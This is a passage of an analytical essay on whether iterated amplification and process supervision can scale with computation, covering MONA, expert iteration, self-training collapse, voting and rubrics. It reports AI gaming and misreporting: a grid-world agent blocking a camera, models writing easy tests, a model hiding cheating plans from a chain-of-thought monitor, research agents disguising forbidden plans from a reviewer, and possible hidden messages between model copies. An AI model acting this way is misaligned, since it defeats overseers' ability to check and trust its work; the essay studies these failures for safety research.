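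These are real gains from a human-designed split, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The method also lets the model retry failed attempts and learn from the successful retries, which could explain part of the improvement. Each update took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long on three of the tasks, although it was about 11 per cent faster on ScienceWorld. Both methods had the same number of updates, so the results don't show which would do better with equal computation. The subtask lists also took several rounds of revision, and dividing a task into categories such as "reasoning" and "tool use" worked less well than dividing it into successive stages.

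The result still determines the size of the reward, so this is outcome supervision with human advice about who or what deserves the credit. Amplification relies much more on human judgement because it has no measured result to assign credit for.

### Rewarding approval instead of consequences

Uesato and colleagues also argued for judging steps on grounds that their mathematics problems couldn't test. Suppose an assistant talks to the same users for months and training rewards it for their total satisfaction. It might learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to influence them, though it still could.

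Christiano suggested using this kind of feedback in the distillation step. In his 2023 discussion of language model agents, he proposed improving a model's answers through chains of thought and decomposition, then training the model to produce the improved answers directly. The original form of amplification trains the model by imitation, which he thought had a good chance of being uncompetitive because it harms performance and produces odd side effects.

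Christiano preferred process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an action never depends on what happens when the model carries it out. Instead, an overseer evaluates the action in advance, perhaps after reading a justification, hearing a debate or consulting other AI systems. He expected this to be about as safe as imitation and more competitive, and guessed that it might reduce the chance of a fatal competitiveness problem by 30 per cent. But he still saw a good chance that it would fail to compete. Developers would then need new techniques or a careful way of using results.

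Another participant thought that changing the training objective was riskier than training a larger model by imitation. Proposing an action already has consequences if an overseer discusses it with a large group of people and AI assistants, and a model could learn to influence that discussion. Christiano preferred a smaller model trained with process-based rewards to a larger one trained by imitation. He said he would quickly change his mind if such rewards turned out to make deception more likely at the same level of ability.

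Google DeepMind tested a similar idea in 2025 with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer considers an action's likely long-term effects when deciding whether to approve it, but the action's reward in training does not depend on what actually happens later.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that its faulty programs could pass. MONA removed this incentive because choosing easy tests no longer earned credit for the program's later success. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in more boxes for extra reward, but with MONA it did the intended task.

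MONA prevented both tricks without the researchers having to detect them. But it also prevents the agent from learning a good long-term plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the value of the early steps. For example, an overseer who thought one of the sacrifices AlphaZero discovered in chess was a blunder would reject the move, and the agent would never learn that it wins. MONA's performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, the human limit that critics of amplification worry about. MONA also doesn't stop a model from fooling the overseer within a single step.

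### Whether rewarding steps spoils the visible reasoning

OpenAI argued in 2023 that process supervision has a direct safety benefit because it trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse. Such reasoning should also be easier to interpret. Rewarding results, by contrast, may reinforce a bad process that happens to work.

The opposing view is that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good teaches it to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's own researchers found evidence for this in 2025. A reasoning model was cheating on programming tasks and writing its plans to cheat in its chain of thought, so a second model that read the chain of thought could often catch it. The researchers then penalised the first model for revealing these plans. With enough training, it stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

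The two results are compatible. In 2023, OpenAI used step scores to choose between solutions to mathematics problems, where a step that looks correct usually is. In the 2025 experiment, training rewarded the model for cheating and penalized it for admitting to it, so the model did best by hiding its cheating.

The danger also depends on whether a system needs its visible steps to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues noted that most of a language model's reasoning may happen inside the network, so its written steps may not reflect it. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, whose parts each do a separate piece of the work. In amplification, a helper sees only its own question and H sees only the helper's answer, so the text between them has to carry the information. Copies of a model could still hide messages in that text if training rewarded them for it. Participants in the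 2023 discussion disagreed about how serious this risk is, and one pointed to evidence that rewording the text removes much of the hidden information.

For a single reasoning model, the 2025 result gives developers a safety reason not to reward the chain of thought at all. They can then read it for signs of cheating, but they have to train the model on something else, usually its results.

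## The reply that amplification also scales with computation

According to premise 3, human knowledge of how to split tasks limits what an amplified system can do. Defenders can answer that amplification is a form of search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. The human contributes only a rule for coordinating the search, so the system should keep improving as computation grows.

### Delegation in place of tree search

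Amplification closely resembles expert iteration. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes expert iteration as a loop in which an expert improves individual decisions by planning ahead, and an apprentice learns from those decisions and then guides the expert's next search.

Christiano made the comparison in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero learned a function p that predicted, from the current board, which move the program would eventually choose, and a function v that predicted who would win. To choose a move, the program ran 1,600 steps of tree search guided by p and v. It then trained p to predict the result of the search, so p could soon find good moves immediately. With a better p, the same 1,600 steps found even better moves.

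| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | p and v | X |
| Slow system that improves on it | Tree search guided by p and v | H, with copies of X answering subquestions |
| What the fast system learns to predict | The move that the search chose, and the winner | The answer that H reached |
| Outside measure of success | Who won the game | None |

This loop can use extra computation in several ways. More rounds let X learn to answer questions that need another level of splitting. More calls per question let H examine more considerations or check doubtful answers. A larger network can copy the slow system more accurately. None of this requires new human knowledge, as long as H's way of splitting questions still works on the harder ones.

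The reply also depends on the finished model being free to learn its own shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving an interesting problem in separate parts can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But if the model doesn't have to copy H's method, an inefficient decomposition means training takes more computation, not necessarily that the finished model is inefficient. If that is right, the bitter lesson supports only the weak conclusion that amplification is slower.

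### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks. In each, X received a set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and had to answer questions about them. A hand-written program replaced the human H, and H' learned to imitate that program. The last column shows how many times the researchers had to consult the program.

| Task | What X had to work out | Queries to the program |
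|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after the same reshuffling is repeated up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
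| Union find | The label belonging to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares amplification with training networks directly on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and needed, at worst, modestly more training steps. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own training answers. Each answer took between three and ten calls to the model being trained (X) and the model imitating the human (H'), and X then trained on it about ten times. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so producing them added no wall-clock time.

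The networks that learned from true answers needed tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many as the demonstrations of splitting questions that amplification used. This gives the reply some support, because computation turned a small amount of expert knowledge into a much larger set of training examples. Needing fewer examples would matter most if people had to supply them, but in these experiments a program could generate true answers with almost no effort.

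The tasks were also unusually easy to split. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy splits people would use. Someone has to choose training questions that cover every kind of subquestion H might ask. The researchers could do this for the toy tasks, but they expected it to take careful design for realistic ones.

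### The thirteenth power by hand

Permutation powering shows how the loop saves work. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose there are eight items and σ moves them around a single loop:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 moves, written σ^13(1). The program that replaced H used two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

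σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H proceeds as follows:

1. H asks X for σ^6(1), and X answers 3.
2. H asks X for σ^6(3), and X answers 8.
3. H looks up σ(8), which is 5, and gives 5 as the answer.

X learned sixth powers in the same way, from pairs of third powers. From item 1, three moves lead to item 2, and three more lead to item 3. H can find third powers without X by looking up three single moves.

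Without distillation, H would have to work through the whole tree for every question. The thirteenth power splits into two sixth powers, which split into four third powers. Those take twelve lookups, and the extra move at the end makes thirteen, as many as H would need to follow the arrows one at a time. A tree that doubles at each level has 32 questions at the bottom after five levels and more than a million after twenty.

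With distillation, H asks X two questions and looks up at most one move, however high the power, because X has already learned the level below. Each round of training adds another level, so the number of rounds grows with the depth of the tree rather than the number of questions at the bottom. This works only if a network of reasonable size can learn each new level, and on harder tasks it may not be able to.

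The trained network doesn't have to follow one item around the loop either. It receives the whole permutation at once, so it could compute the second power for all eight items together, then the fourth and the eighth. It could then combine the eighth, the fourth and a single move to get the thirteenth. This method would do equally well in training because it gives the same answers.

The shortest-path task shows that H can start with something much weaker than an exact rule. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X for a suggestion and also gets an alternative, which may be just a random neighbour of x. H checks that both are neighbours of x and, if they are, keeps the one that X estimates is closer to y. X's comparisons are of little use at first, but they improve as X learns, and H can use them to produce better training answers. This is much closer to how AlphaGo Zero improved than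 to a person dividing a problem neatly into parts.

### What keeps the loop tied to the truth

In the discussion of Christiano's comparison, one participant pointed out that somebody eventually wins each game of Go, which keeps AlphaGo Zero's predictions from drifting away from reality. Even two players making random moves produce a winner. The person who replied conceded that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

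In those experiments, however, H always received the correct answer when it looked up a single move or a link in a network. If X had answered 1 to every question, H would still have looked up σ(1) in the last step of the thirteenth power and given 4 as the training answer. H would have worked out squares and cubes entirely from lookups. Training on these answers would have moved X away from always answering 1.

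In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without such lookups. The model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The researchers treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. Voting improved the model's answers, as an amplification step should, and training then taught the model to give the better answers directly.

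Training a model to agree with its own answers at first worked about as well as training on true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the base model's score on three competition tests. But on a harder set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, because that was the easiest way to make its answers agree.

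*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained by majority vote that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel. The model received full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

This is probably a general weakness of rewards that come only from the model itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards, some based on agreement between answers and others on the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. They argue that such training strengthens what the model already tends to believe, so it helps when confident answers are usually right and does harm when they are usually wrong. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model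 than on the training setup.

Majority voting is a much cruder form of amplification than having H direct helpers. H would notice if every answer were 0, and would keep supplying new transcripts throughout training. The experiments therefore don't show that amplification would collapse, but they do show that early gains from a loop of this kind are poor evidence that it will keep working with ten times as much computation. H would also find it harder to notice subtler errors that the helpers share. If every helper wrongly reported that a study of iron supplements had assigned its treatments at random, H might pass the error on, and the next model would learn it.

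*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to make its own evaluator approve wrong solutions. Supplying true answers for just 1 per cent of the problems prevented this. He and colleagues also found that performance kept improving when the reward came from checks that are easier than solving the problem, although they call this evidence preliminary.

Researchers who extend AlphaZero's method to language have kept an outside check as well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) trains a model called PAWN on improved versions of its own written explanations of chess positions. When the improved version recommends a different line of play, Stockfish compares the two at the first move that differs. The researchers discard the new explanation if its move is illegal or worse than the original's. Amplification was meant for tasks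 that have no equivalent of Stockfish, so its developers would have to find true answers to at least some of the smaller questions.

### Where the improvement stops

Suppose the loop stays stable. It settles when another round no longer changes X's answers, in other words when:

X = Amplify^H(X)

Only the correct answer for the thirteenth power satisfies this, because the splitting rule is exact and the lookups are correct. But the loop settles an open question on the answer HCH would give, which may be wrong.

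X can improve in every round and still approach a limit. If each round made X 10 per cent better on some scale, 25 rounds would make it almost eleven times better. But if the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. The reply establishes that amplification scales as far as its rivals only if "helps at all" remains true at every level of ability, and by enough to matter.

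Some limits would remain no matter how many helpers H could call. Suppose each call lasts an hour, and a person knows something useful but can recall it only after hearing a 61-minute sequence of clues. A million calls won't produce the answer, because no single helper ever hears the whole sequence. This would matter a great deal if a rival system used the same knowledge to make better predictions, though it might not if the knowledge is trivial.

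Christiano has posed a more realistic test, in which people who have never learned calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must still write correct sentences about it. He considered this a hard problem. One critic posed a similar challenge, in which agents who initially know only arithmetic, and also work for one day each, must invent an advanced method for training neural networks. The critic doubted they could do it without blindly running some larger procedure that none of them understood. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers that way. Nobody has tested this on a task of that difficulty.

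Distillation may also impose a limit. In the discussion of the AlphaGo Zero comparison, one participant expected that developers would have to restrict how X learns before anyone could trust it, and that the same loop with unrestricted learning would produce a stronger system. The participant gave a 5 per cent chance that a safe version would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These were rough personal guesses about a narrow version of amplification, but they illustrate how a method that scales with computation can still lose to one that uses computation better.

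### How errors multiply

Large trees also multiply errors. If an answer depends on 32 independent parts, and each part is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.99^32 ≈ 0.72

Five rounds would have this effect if every answer depended on two answers from the round before. After ten rounds, the answer would depend on 1,024 parts, and the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 30,000.

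The 2018 experiments showed a mild version of the problem. X was always a little less accurate than the slower system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed X to answer several questions correctly. The errors stayed small enough for training to succeed, but the deepest questions in permutation powering needed only about five levels.

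More computation can correct many of these errors. Suppose three copies answer each of the 32 parts and H takes the majority answer. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance of error on each part falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, because at least two copies must be wrong. The chance that all 32 parts are right then rises from 72 to 99 per cent. This takes three times as many calls.

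Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of a small language model and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability:

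1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p were 99 per cent, a lead of three votes would give about a 34 per cent chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four would give about a 99 per cent chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s · ln s. In the actual run, the model made far fewer than one error in a hundred on typical moves, and MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake with a lead of three.

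This is strong evidence that compounding errors need not prevent very long chains of delegated work. It is much weaker evidence that human decomposition can scale to any task, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into single moves and the strategy for choosing them. They deliberately separated carrying out a plan from the insight needed to devise one. The cost also rises exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, so the method depends on someone finding a way to divide the task into very small parts.

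Voting also requires that the right answer be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to about 23 per cent. Even in the Hanoi puzzle, the model repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. But copies of X share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake in a short, correctly formatted answer, which this filter would miss.

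Open questions are also difficult because they can have many good answers. Three helpers might each propose a different sensible diet for the woman with low iron, leaving no majority to follow. They could discuss the proposals and vote on which are acceptable, but this helps only if they can recognise a good diet better than chance.

H can also use the connections between parts to check them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, study this mathematically, using methods that engineers developed to recover data lost in transmission. If a check on the first three steps of a proof fails and other agents have confirmed steps 1 and 2, then step 3 must be wrong, even if the agent responsible for it never replied. Such deductions can fill in many missing answers, but some groups of claims stay unresolved however many rounds of messages the agents exchange.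 Designers then have to add new checks in the right places.

Their guarantees assume that an agent either gives a correct answer or gives none. They do not cover confident mistakes or failures that affect many agents together. Extra computation is therefore good at correcting occasional slips and recovering missing answers, but much less reliable against a misconception that H and all the helpers share.

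### The "sweet lesson"

The idea that safety methods should take advantage of growing computation applies well beyond amplification. In *The Sweet Lesson* (May 2025), Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, proposed it as a corollary of Sutton's essay. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. A longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence that the winning answer is honest. Another example is testing security measures by having one team attack them while another defends them. Longer tests should give better estimates of the risk.

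Hoogland adds that if more computation brings a method closer to some ideal limit, that limit has to be safe. Researchers can study the limit theoretically and test experimentally whether real training comes close to it. For amplification the limit is HCH, so developers would need reasons to trust HCH as well as evidence that X is approaching it.

One reader asked what was new about this, since researchers already talked about "scalable" alignment. Hoogland answered that scalable oversight means extending human oversight to systems with superhuman abilities, which is not necessarily the same as reliably turning computation into better alignment. Methods such as debate and amplification often do improve with computation, but their designers tend to hope for this without saying so, rather than require it.

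In MAKER, for example, extra votes make a long sequence of moves more reliable, but a person could already check any one of those moves. Voting would do little for city officials who cannot tell which of two transit designs is better, unless someone first found smaller questions that the helpers could answer correctly and whose answers would together show which was better.

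## The reply that the lesson is about capability, not oversight

Search and learning can find whatever scores highest on a given measure, but someone has to choose the measure first. City officials who cannot tell which of two transit designs is better, for example, will not find out just by buying more computation. Amplification is a way of producing the measure, so its defenders can accept Sutton's account of how machines become capable and still deny that the account counts against amplification.

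Capability here means a system's ability to score well on a given measure, while oversight means deciding what deserves a high score and checking that the system earned it. Sutton's four cases all concern capability, because the rules of a game or a set of labels already defined success in each.

### Two transit designs and a game of Go

Christiano and colleagues work through the transit example in an appendix. H asks copies of X to compare the usefulness and total cost of the two designs and to look for risks in each. All three questions split again. To compare usefulness, the copies can identify groups of passengers whom each design serves well or badly, forecast how many people will travel, and estimate how often delays will occur. To compare cost, they can look up similar projects and work out how this one differs.

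According to the appendix, if an external measure of quality existed, nobody would need to propose such a breakdown, and an AI system could search for whatever predictor worked best. Sutton would recommend the same. Without such a measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest using the breakdown to define the task.

The step where H combines the answers shows most clearly what "define" means. Suppose design A saves 100,000 commuters ten minutes a day each, while design B saves 20,000 people in a district without trains thirty minutes a day each. A saves a million minutes and B saves 600,000, so A is better if every minute counts equally. If the officials think a minute matters twice as much to people who have no other transport, B's total rises to 1.2 million and B is better. A bigger computer can improve the forecasts of passengers and minutes, but it can't discover the right weight, because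 the weight is a decision about what the city wants. The city must also decide which risks to accept and how to trade costs now against costs later.

The rules of Go define what counts as success. A win by half a point is a win, so AlphaGo Zero could adopt any style of play that led to more wins. But suppose a teacher wants a program that gives beginners an enjoyable and instructive game. More search would make the program better at beating them. The teacher first needs a way to score how enjoyable and instructive a game is, which is an oversight problem even though the game is Go.

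However, the transit breakdown involves both weighing one group's minutes against another's and forecasting passenger numbers, and the reply is a good defense only of the weighing, which expresses what people want. A passenger forecast has a correct answer, even if nobody learns it for ten years. H forecasts by taking current usage, correcting for measurement errors, and extending the trend. Learned predictors have often beaten human methods of this sort, so the bitter lesson can still apply to H's forecasting.

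### Automated researchers with a score to raise

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how far search can go once people have built the measure. In the experiment, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

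The agents were trying to raise a score based on three to five tests for each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean across the tests. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on one test and none on another, its geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0) = 0, whereas a method that closes 0.4 on both gets 0.4. An ordinary average would rate the two methods equally. The geometric mean therefore favours methods that change behaviour generally over methods that exploit one test. The researchers found that agents working on a single test did not produce improvements that generalised.

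When the agents were scored on several tests, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

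Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no difference. This looks like a small new instance of the bitter lesson, although agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier human research. The researchers tried removing that survey only once, in a run on flattery, and the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

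In another trial, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score in automated safety audits to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Amplification also uses weaker systems to help train stronger ones, but in this trial the weaker system had a score to improve.

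People chose the failures, built the tests, kept one test hidden and disqualified methods that damaged the model's other skills. They also had to guard against cheating, which turned up in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should find promising methods, and people should refine them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a similar division for "number-go-up" tasks, with people still deciding which numbers are worth raising.

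The experiment therefore supports the distinction between capability and oversight where a good measure exists. It can't show what agents would do about a failure that nobody has learned to test for. It also didn't involve anyone splitting questions for a model to learn from, so it isn't evidence that amplification would produce good measures.

### When the overseer cannot separate good from better

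One objection is that this distinction is too neat, because poor oversight also limits capability. A model learns from differences in reward, as R1-Zero did. If H could not tell a brilliant transit plan from a competent one, both would get the same reward, and training would not favour the brilliant one. Sutton had a similar worry in 2001 about systems that rely on people to check their knowledge.

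Human judgement can be weak on hard tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal. Different researchers' preferences among proposals for the same question matched 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, and sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work. Discussion did not always help. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 per cent overall, but 68 per cent for judgements that researchers said they held with strong confidence. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher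 out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time.

The difference between 53 and 77 per cent accuracy greatly affects how many raters a reliable majority vote needs. If each rater picks the better of two proposals 77 per cent of the time, and raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of seven will be right about 95 per cent of the time. At 53 per cent, the same reliability takes about 750 raters. Adding more raters does not correct a misconception that they all share.

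The objection is correct that oversight can hold capability back, but oversight holds back the rival method too. Abandoning amplification doesn't give a developer a signal that separates good plans from better ones. On tasks like these, improving that signal may be the best way to build a more capable system, and amplification is one attempt to do that.

This reply leaves amplification's defenders with a problem, though, because calling H's work "oversight" doesn't remove the limit on what H can judge. If H can't recognise a brilliant plan even with help from many copies of X, an amplified system will level off at that point, and a rival with a slightly better training signal will pass it.

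### Proxies, reward models and rubrics

A rival's signal doesn't have to be perfect. Developers might use a proxy, meaning something measurable that usually goes with what they want, such as the number of passengers in a line's first year. They could also train a reward model on people's ratings, or have a language model write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Another model then grades every answer:

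score = w1 · s1 + w2 · s2 + … + wm · sm

Here s1 is how well the answer meets the first criterion and w1 is the number of points that criterion is worth. A rubric for transit plans might give three points for a realistic budget, two for access for disabled passengers and one for a construction timetable.

A rubric is itself a decomposition, but it splits up the judging and doesn't restrict how the model solves the task. Some human structure remains if people write the criteria or have to approve them. Rubrics can also be combined with amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would use H and the copies of X to learn a reward function, and then train X to maximise it. H and the copies of X could, for example, grade a plan's budget much more carefully than a single model reading it once.

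The price of a proxy is reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A simple model shows two ways in which this can happen. Let V be how much better than average a plan really is, let E be the error in its score, and let U be the score:

U = V + E

If V and E are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero, the average true quality of plans with score U is:

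U · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If quality and error vary equally, a plan that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points better than average. Searching through more plans still helps, but quality rises only half as fast as the scores. Chen and colleagues faced this mild problem when they took the best of 150 noisy results, and a test the agents had never seen was a reasonable check for it.

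The problem gets worse when the model can influence E. Inventing convincing passenger forecasts may be easier than finding a better route, and if the rubric gives both the same points, training will favour inventing forecasts. Extra computation then goes into raising E, and V may fall. DeepSeek saw something like this when a model's helpfulness scores kept rising while it got worse at programming.

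Critics of amplification can answer that proxies also improve with computation. A reader of *The Sweet Lesson* pointed to evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that when the reward model was made larger and the trained model stayed the same size, the proxy and the true reward diverged less during training. But in practice the trained model grows too, and becomes better able to find errors in the proxy. The "true" reward in that study also came from another model that stood in for people, so the result does not cover mistakes that people make.

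In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results for 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent.

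That makes the harm from proxies look manageable, at least when several tests, a hidden test and a monitor protect the score. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimised harder for reward might manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring. A monitor can also catch only cheating it recognises, and amplification is meant for tasks where bad answers are hard to recognise.

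*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, and warns of reward hacking. This is one commentator's impression. If it is right, a monitor that looks for broken rules would miss the problem, because an agent can follow every rule of a task and still aim for a high grade instead of the user's purpose.

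Proxies therefore give the rival a usable signal on many tasks that lack an outside measure, and premise 4 doesn't require a perfect signal. Oversight is still necessary, because someone has to notice when a high score no longer means a good answer.

### Whether judgement carries over from checkable tasks

The rival may need very little training signal on the hard tasks. It could learn good judgement on tasks whose results are easy to check and then apply it elsewhere, just as a student who has learned to reason carefully in mathematics may become a better planner. If this worked well enough, developers could train a model on mathematics, programming and experiments with measurable results, and then ask it for economic policy.

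*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It looks at points in long tasks where an agent has to choose between two directions, and labels the better choice by what happened later in the recorded attempts. A student model trained on such judgements also chose better in tasks it had not seen. When it advised another agent, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. So judgement learned from results can transfer to new tasks, but these tasks had recorded results too, which is how the researchers knew that the advice was good.

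Results in political science are more mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Designing a study to answer a given question is closer to the skills that checkable tasks teach, while deciding which question matters is closer to choosing the measure.

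*IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse. AI agents read the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the benchmark compared with the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The agents fell well short, and their main weakness was turning a direction into a concrete approach, rather than finding the direction. However, the benchmark scores proposals by their resemblance to what people went on to do, so an agent would lose marks for choosing a better approach than the community's. The result is therefore stronger evidence that machines choose differently from people than that they choose badly.

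METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested both kinds of task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were rapidly improving at the skills needed for AI research and development. Their tests included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set. They also reported improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

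Models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The transfer objection predicts the progress on hard-to-score tasks, but METR's results do not establish its cause. Developers also train models on human ratings and on expert writing, either of which could explain some of the improvement.

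The proposal-judging test by Baig and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the objection. Models saw two proposals and predicted which one safety researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at practical agent work. Any gains these models had made in mathematics and programming did not carry over to agreement with the researchers.

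With only 92 pairs, however, a model that guesses will score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60 per cent. Fable 5's score may reflect more than luck, because it rose from 48 to 60 per cent as the model spent more computation on its reasoning. No other model improved with extra computation in both versions of the test.

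Some of the failures also had a specific cause. Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Both people and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so much of its shortfall came from the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Developers could probably fix this habit, so the poor scores are weaker evidence of a lasting limit.

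The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Low scores therefore show that these models can't yet replace the researchers' judgements, but not whose judgements lead to better research. To find that out, someone would have to carry out the proposals and decide which results were valuable.

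Even excellent transfer would leave part of the problem unsolved. A model trained on checkable forecasts might become very good at predicting both how many people will use a transit line and which plan officials will praise. What its training rewarded would determine which skill it used when giving advice. The officials would also need some way of assessing the advice to confirm that the model's good judgement carried over to their city.

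The transfer objection still weakens the case for amplification. If a model can already make sound forecasts and explain its reasons, people may only need to choose the weights and check a few important claims, rather than train it on answers from a whole tree of questions.

### What the reply leaves of the argument

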